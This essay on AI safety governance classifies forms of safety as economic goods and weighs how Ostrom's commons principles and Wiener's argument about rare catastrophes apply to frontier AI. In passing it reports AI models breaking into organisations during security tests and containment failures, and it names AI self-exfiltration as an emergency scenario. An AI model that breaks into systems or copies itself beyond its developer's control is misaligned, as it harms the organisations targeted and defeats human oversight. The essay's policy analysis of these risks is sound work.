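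Governments face a similar choice. Blomquist and colleagues explain that a state may worry more about its competitors having advanced AI than about the technology's risks, and then it has little reason to share safety advances. They suggest that countries outside these rivalries could take the lead in sharing, but the countries with the most capable AI are currently competing with one another.

Safety knowledge remains non-subtractable despite this competition, because a method works just as well when a rival uses it. Sharing the method does shrink the owner's advantage, which depends on others not having it. A company can therefore truthfully say that sharing doesn't use up its research and still lose money by sharing it.

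Guest and colleagues propose sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This would create a club whose members qualify by their purpose instead of by paying a fee. It is a sensible way to handle a finding that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the developer that most needs a safety method may be a reckless one that the club has most reason to keep out.

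### Keeping people from creating the risk

Very few organisations can now train the most capable AI systems. According to Garrido-Merchán, only a handful of firms and states have the necessary clusters of specialised chips. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had more than doubled each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Governments can add to this barrier by restricting trade in chips, which are much easier to stop at a border than ideas. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

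Openly released models weaken both barriers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without paying for its training and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. They still need some computing power, but far less than the developer used. The developer can't recall the copies, so one decision to publish can permanently end everyone else's ability to keep people from using the model.

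How long exclusion lasts therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. There was still a gap in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi's new open model scored 46.3 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and open models may lag by more or less in a particular dangerous skill than in general ability.

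Xiaomi's closest open rivals in that comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also came from Chinese companies, four years after the chip restrictions began. The restrictions may have slowed these companies but haven't excluded them from building highly capable systems.

A short lag still has some value. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, three months may be long enough for engineers to repair many of them before anyone can download a similar model. Three months is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. Governments could try to lengthen this period. Guest and colleagues recommend blocking malicious groups' access to large computing clusters and limiting open release of the most powerful models.

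### Exclusion as a policy choice

These examples suggest that excludability often depends on people's decisions. Malkin and Wildavsky (1991) take this idea furthest in *Why the Traditional Distinction between Public and Private Goods Should be Abandoned*, arguing that society decides where the boundary between public and private goods lies, so a public good in one community may be a private good in another. They want analysts to state their values instead of hiding them behind a technical-sounding classification.

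Others keep the distinction but accept that the boundary can move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that the features economists use to define public goods depend on technology, values and tastes. *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods* proposes separating a good's basic properties from those it has in a given society, since goods can change from private to public and back.

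That separation works well for safety knowledge. Any number of developers can use it at once, but whether anyone can withhold it depends on patents, confidentiality agreements and publication rules. A government could make a test method public by requiring companies to disclose it as a condition of selling their systems, or keep it secret by classifying it. Someone who calls safety knowledge a public good may therefore be describing the law or proposing to change it.

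But Malkin and Wildavsky's argument doesn't apply equally to everything people call AI safety. No law could exclude some people from the benefits of humanity's survival. A policy can also be easier to adopt than to reverse, since a government can publish a secret but can't make it secret again.

Policy can also affect subtractability. A risk budget, for example, becomes subtractable only when governments set a limit on total risk, whereas other resources run down even without a rule.

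### Evaluators, computing power and response teams

If a thorough test of an AI system takes ten evaluators a month, a team of thirty can test three systems a month, and a fourth developer must wait or release its system untested. Computing power is limited in the same way. Evaluators' time and computing power are also easy to withhold, which makes them private goods. An employer can hire an evaluator to work only for it, and a company can refuse to rent out its chips.

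Markets usually supply private goods fairly well, but safety evaluators are scarce because companies have too little reason to hire them when most of the benefit of testing goes to outsiders. The shortage of evaluators is therefore largely caused by the shortage of safety. Rationing the existing evaluators would help decide which systems to test first, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to train more evaluators.

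Tests can also get used up. If a test's questions become public, they may end up in the training data for later models, which can then pass by reproducing memorized answers. Testers can slow this down by keeping some questions secret. A method for writing tests may stay useful for years, even though each set of questions loses some of its value as more people see it.

Emergency response is a less obvious case. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed. He considers the ability to absorb disasters a public good, because many people benefit from it while a few have to fund standby staff or accept slower releases. Companies also resist committing to a plan in advance because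 vague promises leave them more room to bargain.

Like the village canal, this capacity needs regular upkeep, and it runs down mainly through neglect. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, live monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

Mengesha proposes a public registry to help maintain this capacity. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. They could share the list of scenarios widely but the plans only with those who would have to act on them. The scenarios would then be closer to a public good and the plans closer to a club good.

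Responders' time is subtractable, although Mengesha doesn't discuss this. Suppose a national team can handle two serious AI incidents at once. A second incident would take nothing from the first, but a third would have to wait. Several incidents might well happen together, for example if many companies used the same flawed software. The team also couldn't sensibly turn away a company that hadn't contributed to its costs, because that company's runaway system might threaten everyone. The team is therefore a common-pool resource when it is overloaded, but more like a public good when it has capacity to spare.

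### Trust that one company can lose for all

Public trust is another candidate for a common-pool resource. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons" when people can't easily judge one company separately from its competitors, so that one company's misconduct damages them all. Barnett and King collect several cases in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. After one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by about 1 per cent on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

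Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary standards that included plant tours and meetings with local communities. Barnett and King examined 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which killed or injured someone. They measured how the share prices of other companies in their sample of 735 moved in the five days after each accident.

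| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost an average of about 1 per cent of its value. If there were eleven companies, each worth $10 billion, an accident in the middle period would have cost the company responsible about $100 million and the other ten about $1.1 billion in total. A company that considered only its own share price would ignore more than nine-tenths of the damage to the industry.

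The timing fits the theory, but share prices move for many reasons, and the accidents explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. Barnett and King checked whether the effect of Bhopal had simply worn off with time and found no good evidence that it had.

The benefits of Responsible Care were also hard to withhold from non-members. After the programme began, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry, and non-members gained as much from this as members did. Within the industry, trust therefore meets both criteria for a common-pool resource, because one company's accident leaves less trust for the others and no company can stop a competitor from relying on what remains.

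The comparison with a fishery is imperfect, however, and a polluted lake may be a better one. A fisher wants the fish he takes, while a careless company wants to save money on safety and loses trust as a by-product. Barnett and King accept that companies can't physically deplete a reputation like a fish stock, though they can damage it badly enough to threaten the whole industry.

The American nuclear industry shows how long the damage can last. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators approved no new plants for more than thirty years. Barnett and King attribute this to deep public concern about safety, although rising costs had led companies to cancel orders before the accident.

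Plant operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that an event at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the industry's poor safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes one of INPO's methods, an annual closed meeting where chief executives see all their companies ranked from best to worst.

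Public trust can also grow without safety improving. Studies that Barnett and King cite found that members of Responsible Care didn't reduce their pollution faster than other companies. The programme still benefited the industry, apparently by reassuring people. Guest and colleagues warn that some AI alignment work could create a false sense of security, which might lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Public trust is a valuable resource for developers even if they don't deserve it, but in that case it doesn't benefit the public.

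### Whether the 2026 incidents hurt other AI companies

If AI companies share a reputation, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 should have had consequences for its competitors. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure can't explain why the FTC started, though it may have affected what investigators asked later.

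However, Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI alone. In this case, a politician did distinguish the company responsible from its competitors.

The effects of OpenAI's incident are also hard to separate from those of other companies' failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. If officials became more suspicious of Anthropic after that, they had a reason unrelated to OpenAI. The White House Accord in September covered six companies, which looks like a response to the industry as a whole. But it was voluntary, and it came after AI executives had called for a slower pace.

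Investors don't seem to have lost confidence even in OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in late September that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. A valuation reflects many things, including a new flagship model, so it might have been higher without the incident. Nobody can repeat Barnett and King's test properly, because OpenAI had no public share price and large listed competitors such as Alphabet earn most of their money from other products.

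Competitors can gain from one another's troubles. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American brewing in which a state's ban on alcohol led to more breweries in neighbouring states. Once too many nearby states had bans, the number of breweries fell, because people began to doubt whether the whole industry was legitimate. AI companies might likewise win customers from a rival that has a minor accident, but all of them might lose customers after a major one.

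So far, the evidence for a shared reputation in AI is weak, but the incidents of 2026 were much less frightening than Bhopal or Three Mile Island. Chemical companies lost little from one another's accidents until Bhopal. An AI accident that killed many people would be a better test of the theory.

### What each kind of AI safety is

The table applies both tests to the things people call AI safety. It gives the condition wherever the answer depends on a policy or on how busy people are.

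| What "AI safety" refers to | Can anyone be kept out? | Does use leave less for others? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a global catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |
| Published safety knowledge | No | No | Public good |
| Safety knowledge kept secret or shared among members | Yes, until it leaks or others discover it | No | Club good |
| Total risk tolerated, with a binding limit | Only if governments can control who develops dangerous systems | Yes, if developers want more risk than the limit allows | Common-pool resource where control is weak, private good where governments issue enforceable permits |
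| Total risk, with no limit | Nobody can escape the danger | One person's exposure doesn't reduce another's | Shared bad |
| Public trust in AI developers | Not easily within the industry | Yes, if people judge companies together | Probably a common-pool resource, though companies damage it instead of consuming it |
| Evaluators' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private goods |
| Emergency-response capacity | Not sensibly, if the emergency threatens everyone | Only when responders are overloaded | Public good in quiet times, common-pool resource in a crisis |

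## Which lessons from commons governance carry over under each classification

Elinor Ostrom derived her design principles from communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. People can exhaust all of these, but much of what people call AI safety can't run out. The principles may still be useful, because each one works only if the resource has certain properties, and other kinds of goods may have them too.

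### The eight principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom and her colleagues first looked for particular rules that sustained shared resources. The successful communities turned out to have different rules, but they had some broader features in common. In 1990 she listed eight:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. Fitting rules: limits on use suit local conditions, and users contribute in proportion to what they take.
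3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: monitors check the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The right to organise: outside governments accept that users may make their own rules.
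8. Nested layers: in larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 studies. They drew 77 cases from these studies and recorded which principles each community followed and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They also split three of the principles in two. Many studies didn't mention every principle, so the number of cases varies from row to row.

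| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Contributions in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
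| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users and for contributions in proportion to benefits. It is weakest for nested layers, the only principle whose link with success is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although twice as many cases fit the principle as contradict it.

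These figures show that the principles and success tend to occur together, but don't prove that the principles cause success. For example, one study of 95 Indian forests found that guarded forests were in worse condition, which it attributed to villagers hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on each study's own account of whether a community had succeeded.

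Most criticism of the principles has been theoretical. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the 91 studies averaged 3.73, but the nine that relied mainly on abstract argument averaged 2.33. Critics object most often to the principle of clear boundaries. Herding groups in the African Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go.

A more important limit for AI is that every failure in the data was survivable. Communities lost forests or fish, but people were still around to describe what had gone wrong.

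### What each principle relies on

Fisheries, forests and canals often have five properties that make the principles work. People can identify the users and measure how much they take. Damage shows early, and people can survive a failure and learn from it. The users bear most of the losses.

The table shows which of these properties each principle mainly relies on, and whether the principle still holds under four views of AI safety.

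| Principle | Relies on | Public good | Risk budget | Shared bad | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Identifiable users | Not for beneficiaries, who include everyone | Yes, while developers are few | For those who create the danger, but not for its victims | Yes, but the list must include everyone able to break the rule |
| 2. Fitting rules | Countable units | Only as a way to share costs | Yes, if regulators can measure risk | As a charge on whoever creates the danger | Barely, because everyone's allowance is zero |
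| 3. Collective choice | Users who bear the losses | Yes, through governments | Only if the public also has a say | Only if potential victims take part | Yes, because each party has to consent |
| 4. Monitoring | Countable units and early damage | Yes, to check contributions | Partly, because nobody can see how much risk has built up | Yes, if monitors answer to potential victims | Yes, but monitors must catch nearly every breach |
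| 5. Graduated sanctions | Survivable failure | Yes | For small overruns | For small harms | Only for steps that lead up to a breach |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Identifiable users who share the losses | Yes | Yes, between developers | With difficulty, because the victims could be anyone | Yes |
| 7. The right to organise | Users who bear the losses | Yes | Only within a limit that outsiders set | No, because developers could agree to endanger others | Yes, within a ban that covers everyone |
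| 8. Nested layers | Failure that people can learn from | Yes | For dividing the budget, but not for experimenting with its size | Yes, above a common minimum | Only if every layer keeps to the ban |

The right to organise shows why it matters who bears the losses. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. The government's canals often had modern concrete and steel works, while the farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees. But near the far end of the canal, where water is scarcest, farmers worked their land for the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons a year in their own systems, compared with 1.8 in the government's.

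Those farmers had a strong reason to make good rules because their own crops depended on them. If AI developers set their own limit on catastrophic risk, people outside the companies would bear nearly all of the potential losses, so even a fair vote among developers could permit far too much risk.

Graduated sanctions work only when there is a second chance. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) advises modest penalties for first offenders and harsher ones for repeat offenders. This suits a farmer who takes water out of turn, but an AI developer's first offence could cause a catastrophe. An agreement on mutual restraint can still use small penalties for earlier violations, such as filing a report late or delaying an inspector. A company that kept committing them would then face serious consequences well before it trained a forbidden system.

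According to Ostrom and colleagues, some users of a commons never cooperate, while others will if they can trust the rest. Cooperation can still survive and spread if the selfish group isn't too large at the start. But under mutual restraint, even one developer that never cooperates may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Matching what people take to what they provide

Suppose three farmers irrigate 2, 3 and 5 hectares from a canal that needs 100 days of digging a year. Under Ostrom's second principle, they would dig for 20, 30 and 50 days and receive water in the same proportions. Farmers in the Andean irrigation system of Huayncotas contribute to maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate. Cox and colleagues report that applying this rule to everyone strengthened a shared sense of fairness. Irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico follow a similar rule but relax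 it in dry periods so that every member gets enough water to survive.

The farmers can also enforce the rule easily, because they can cut off the water of anyone who doesn't dig.

A risk budget could work in a similar way. Suppose governments limit the total chance of an AI catastrophe to about 1 per cent a year and allow three developers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points of it. They could charge the developers $2 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion for a joint testing programme, in proportion to their shares of the risk budget.

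Individual allowances are as important as the overall limit. In the north Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the fish for decades, but Ostrom and colleagues report that crews still rushed to catch halibut before their rivals could, which was wasteful and dangerous and gave customers worse fish. A limit on AI risk without individual allowances would likewise reward whichever developer used it up first.

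However, farmers can see how much water a neighbour takes, while regulators would have to estimate each developer's risk. If the third developer's true risk were 1 percentage point instead of the estimated 0.5, it would pay half of what it owed and raise total risk to about 1.5 per cent, and nobody might notice.

This would also make it hard for developers to trade their allowances. Dietz and colleagues describe the American market in sulphur dioxide emission permits as a success, but note that results depend on how predictable the resource is and whether permits are clearly defined and fully exchangeable. One tonne of sulphur dioxide is much like another, but two developers' estimates of a 0.1 per cent risk may not be equally reliable. If one comes from careful tests and the other from a guess, a trade between them could increase the real danger.

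If AI safety is a public good, there are no units to take, but countries can still share the cost of a $10 billion programme in proportion to how much they benefit. People may find this fair for the same reason the farmers do. But the countries that pay can't cut off one that doesn't, so they would need another penalty, such as the loss of market access that the Venice scientists proposed.

If AI risk is a shared bad, the principle doesn't settle who should pay for the programme. The farmers who use the canal also benefit from digging it out, but the people who create the danger from AI are mostly not the people who would benefit from reducing it. Dividing the $10 billion by benefit would charge nearly all of it to the general public, while dividing it by danger created would charge it to the developers.

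Under mutual restraint, everyone's allowance is zero. A ban on nuclear tests, for example, doesn't let a large country carry out more tests than a small one. So there is little to divide proportionally, except perhaps compensation for parties that give up more than others.

The other half of the second principle, that rules should suit local conditions, is still relevant to bans. Cox and colleagues describe how the municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned all harvesting in a forest, including gathering fallen twigs and leaf litter, which villagers had traditionally allowed. Few people obeyed, and the forest came under heavy pressure. An AI agreement that banned a great deal of harmless research might meet similar resistance, which is a good reason to define the forbidden activity narrowly.

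### Monitoring the users and the resource

Monitoring carries over better because all four views of AI safety require it, though what monitors do differs from one view to another. If safety is a public good, they mainly check that countries pay what they promised or carry out the research they agreed to. Discovering a broken promise late costs money, but the other countries can still demand payment.

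A risk budget also requires information about how close developers are to the limit. Fishery managers monitor both the boats and the fish stock. An AI regulator could monitor developers by recording how much computing power each one uses and which safety tests its systems pass. But it would have no equivalent of the fish stock to measure, because the danger leaves no visible trace until something goes wrong.

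People can misjudge even a resource they can count. During the 1980s, Canadian scientists believed stocks of northern cod were recovering, and the government set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. Dietz and colleagues report that small-scale fishers near the shore were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the official figures, but the scientists took too little notice of them. The fishery later collapsed, and Canada stopped all cod fishing there. AI regulators who rely on companies' summary test scores could similarly miss problems that engineers and outside researchers have already seen.

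For a shared bad, much depends on whom the monitors answer to. Villagers in Nepal's Jylachitti forest hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, villagers didn't supervise them, and people were taking too much wood by the end of the study. Cox and colleagues cite this as evidence that monitors should answer to the people who most depend on the resource.

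Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to a resource's users suits a forest, where the users are usually the people who depend on it. In AI development, the companies use the risk budget, but everybody else depends most on avoiding a catastrophe. Monitors who answered to the companies would therefore follow the principle's wording but defeat its purpose. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, instead calls for independent monitors who answer to all interested and affected parties. He warns that this is difficult when companies fund the monitors or supply their information.

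Mutual restraint leaves the least room for error. A warden who catches nineteen of every twenty poachers will save most of the fish. Inspectors with the same success rate against secret attempts to build a forbidden AI system would have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of twenty independent attempts. Good inspections would also deter many people from trying, so there might be far fewer than twenty attempts, but the inspectors would still need a much better record than the warden to provide the same protection.

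Commons research also suggests how to make monitoring easier. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time. They adopted this practice to save water, but it also lets everyone see if somebody takes a turn too early. AI regulators might similarly use the ordinary billing records of companies that rent out computing power to see who is running very large jobs.

### Only one globe to experiment with

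Ostrom and her colleagues recognised early on that global problems would be harder than local ones. In 1999 they listed six difficulties:

- larger numbers of people have to agree;
- people from different cultures may find it harder to recognise shared interests;
- global resources affect one another in complicated ways;
- conditions change faster, so past lessons become less useful;
- countries join treaties voluntarily, so a government can hold out for special privileges;
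- "We have only one globe with which to experiment".

Few developers can build frontier systems, so the number of users is a smaller problem for AI than for climate change. The need for voluntary agreement is an especially serious problem under mutual restraint, because one government that holds out can make the agreement worthless to the rest.

The last difficulty is the most important because it undermines one of the main advantages of local self-government. Ostrom and colleagues point out that when many communities try different rules, each is still just as likely to make a mistake, but the whole region is much less likely to suffer disaster. Suppose five communities each manage their own pasture, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of ruining it. The chance that all five pastures are ruined is 0.03 per cent, and communities that fail can copy those that succeed. In the past,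 people could also move elsewhere after a serious mistake.

If five countries try different rules for AI, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of failure, and any failure would destroy everyone, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Variety protects people only when failures are local, such as a cyberattack on one country's hospitals. In those cases the original argument still holds, and countries can learn a great deal from one another's mistakes.

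Dietz and colleagues identified five conditions that make a commons easier to govern: people can cheaply monitor the resource and its users, change is moderate, communities talk face to face and have close social ties, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. They acknowledged that few places meet all five.

Frontier AI does fairly well on two of these conditions. The leaders of a few large companies can easily meet, and the cost of training keeps most newcomers out, at least until comparable open models appear. Frontier AI does badly on monitoring and very badly on the pace of change. It is uncertain whether the companies, as the users, would support enforcement, since they may endorse audits in general but resist a rule that delays their next product.

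International agreements can succeed without ideal conditions. Dietz and colleagues show that atmospheric concentrations of the main ozone-depleting chemicals were rising faster than carbon dioxide before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The increase slowed by the early 1990s and later appeared to stop. This is encouraging for AI because relatively few companies made the chemicals, just as relatively few develop the most advanced AI. But scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air, so governments could reliably tell whether the agreement was working, which may be harder with an agreement on AI.

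Stern compared local and global commons more systematically. Users of a local commons usually number from tens to a few thousand and share a culture. They extract the resource deliberately, bear most of the costs of overuse and can learn from experience. Global commons involve millions or billions of people, many of whom do damage as a by-product of other activities, and the worst effects may fall on people on other continents or in future generations.

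He concluded that six of Ostrom's eight principles apply to global resources and technological risks, although they become harder to follow. Of the other two, the principle that rules should fit ecological conditions might apply, and the principle of clear boundaries doesn't. He reworded several of the six. For example, he would have rule-makers ensure "meaningful participation" by everyone with an interest, since billions of people can't all attend a meeting. He would also have higher authorities let lower ones make rules and help them with knowledge and resources.

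Stern then added four principles for commons of this kind: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. He worried that when the evidence is uncertain, users will be tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were correct. Developers who shared a risk budget would face the same temptation when estimating their own risk.

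Frontier AI resembles a local commons in having few users and a global one in having potential victims everywhere, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Stern's categories. His reason for rejecting boundaries is weaker here because governments can identify most companies that train frontier systems, even though they can't list everyone who uses fossil fuels. His warning about conflicts of interest is more serious because a few companies make the decisions for many other people.

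### When nobody can learn from the disaster

The mismanagement of rare catastrophes, which Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", is a deeper obstacle than scale. CSER reports that Wiener thinks societies can overcome ordinary commons problems if they learn from experience to act together, but that rare catastrophes offer little or no chance to learn this way.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons: on the politics of apocalypse* (2016), Wiener argues that the inability to learn by trial and error is a better reason for precaution against rare catastrophes than uncertainty is. Fishers may be uncertain about next year's stock, but they can set a catch limit, see what happens and adjust it. People learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from even a long period without one.

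Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a catastrophic risk of 1 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving ten years is 90.4 per cent under the higher figure and 99.0 per cent under the lower one. If ten years pass safely, the probability that the higher figure is correct should fall only from 50 to 48 per cent:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.990) ≈ 0.48.

After a hundred safe years, it would still be 29 per cent. A regulator who relaxed the rules because nothing had gone wrong for a decade would be giving that decade far too much weight.

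This problem affects several of Ostrom's principles, because communities use experience to decide whether a limit is right, which monitoring methods work and how harsh a penalty should be. Stern's advice to plan for change has the same weakness when the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it. His call for investment in science is more useful here, because research can reveal some dangers before anyone experiences them.

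Wiener also gives a reason to doubt collective choice. He observes that the public usually worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but less about rare catastrophes. If that holds for AI, giving the public a greater say in the rules would reduce developers' conflict of interest but might not produce enough caution. Stern recommends public discussion informed by experts, which would help with both problems.

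But Wiener warns that poorly chosen precautions can divert attention from more important dangers or create new catastrophic risks. For example, a ban on certain AI research might prevent an accident but delay a defence against an engineered virus.

His argument is also weaker when small failures resemble large ones. AI developers can learn from the containment failures they have already had and from testing systems in controlled settings. These lessons are useful for any danger that first appears in a mild form, but they would be misleading if a much more capable system failed in a completely new way.

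### Extending Ostrom's ideas beyond fisheries and forests

The case for applying commons research to global problems is compatible with these differences. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives three reasons for thinking that small-scale findings are relevant to international cooperation. Many local and global problems are similar in substance, and their underlying logic is similar despite the difference in scale. Also, a global arrangement that undermines successful local cooperation is unlikely to last.

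The argument from logic works well for AI when developers face a social dilemma. The payoff table for two herders can also describe two developers who would both benefit if both held back. Ostrom's findings about trust, communication and fair rules may therefore help developers reach an agreement. But two situations with the same payoffs can differ greatly in the opportunities people have to recover from a mistake, and that difference matters most to Wiener.

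In her later work on climate change, Ostrom argued for a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, companies, regions and countries act at many levels without waiting for a single global treaty. Many of these actions bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills, which give people a reason to start even when they can't count on everyone else to follow.

*The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, lists the atmosphere that receives greenhouse gases as a common-pool resource, alongside fisheries and forests. Applying commons research to climate is therefore less of a departure from depletable resources than it may seem. This supports applying that research to a risk budget, which resembles a carbon budget, but gives less support for applying it to safety as a pure public good.

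The polycentric approach also depends on how contributions combine. Every tonne of carbon a city saves helps a little, whatever other cities do. If the least careful developer determines the chance of an AI catastrophe, strict rules in a city with no frontier developers may achieve almost nothing. But because these developers are concentrated in a few places, one government can sometimes have a large effect. A rule in California or China could reach several of them, and a government with a large market could require foreign developers to meet its standards too.

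Other researchers have applied Ostrom's ideas directly to new technologies. Bernstein's *Institutional Analysis of Nanotechnology Innovation Network, Phoenix, AZ, USA* (2013) studied about 400 organisations as a commons whose members had to manage the future risks and benefits of nanotechnology. *Collaborative Advantage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes using Ostrom's principles to govern shared science and technology that could help countries deal with common threats. This proposal suits safety knowledge that developers share as a club good, because the club can expel members who break its rules.

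*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside companies, which need employees and AI agents to serve the organisation's goals instead of narrower ones. Rules such as graduated sanctions change what each of them gains from cooperating. In Harré's model, groups also compete, and those that perform better gain influence. This competition can help good rules spread among firms, because one firm can fail without taking the others with it. Rules for humanity as a whole cannot spread this way, because humanity has no comparable groups to compete with.

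Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy of commons-governed AI, published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt to apply Ostrom's principles to AI. It covers five resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Garrido-Merchán combines these with the eight principles to form a grid of forty cells, then places existing and proposed institutions in it according to what they share and how they govern it. For example, a group of hospitals that trains a shared model without pooling patients' raw data does well on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice, but poorly on graduated sanctions. A public computing programme does well on monitoring and official recognition, but gives its users little say in the rules.

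The taxonomy is good evidence that people can use Ostrom's principles to organise some inputs to AI. But catastrophic risk is not one of its five resources, so it doesn't show that the same institutions could limit the total danger. Some could help indirectly. For instance, a community that maintains reliable safety tests would give regulators better information about each developer. Garrido-Merchán also describes computing power as the easiest resource to govern, because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. This makes it a useful point of control for a risk budget or an agreement on mutual restraint.

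The two aims can conflict. Public computing programmes exist partly to reduce the advantage of the few organisations that can afford the largest clusters. If they enabled many more groups to train frontier systems, they would make AI development more equal but also add developers competing for a fixed risk budget. Ostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem with personal watercraft in the United States. Annual sales rose from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years, which brought conflicts with existing users and a disproportionate share of accidents. They warn that when newcomers arrive quickly, existing users may abandon their restraint and join the race to use up the resource. A public programme could avoid adding to that pressure by reserving its computers for safety research and for systems well below the frontier.
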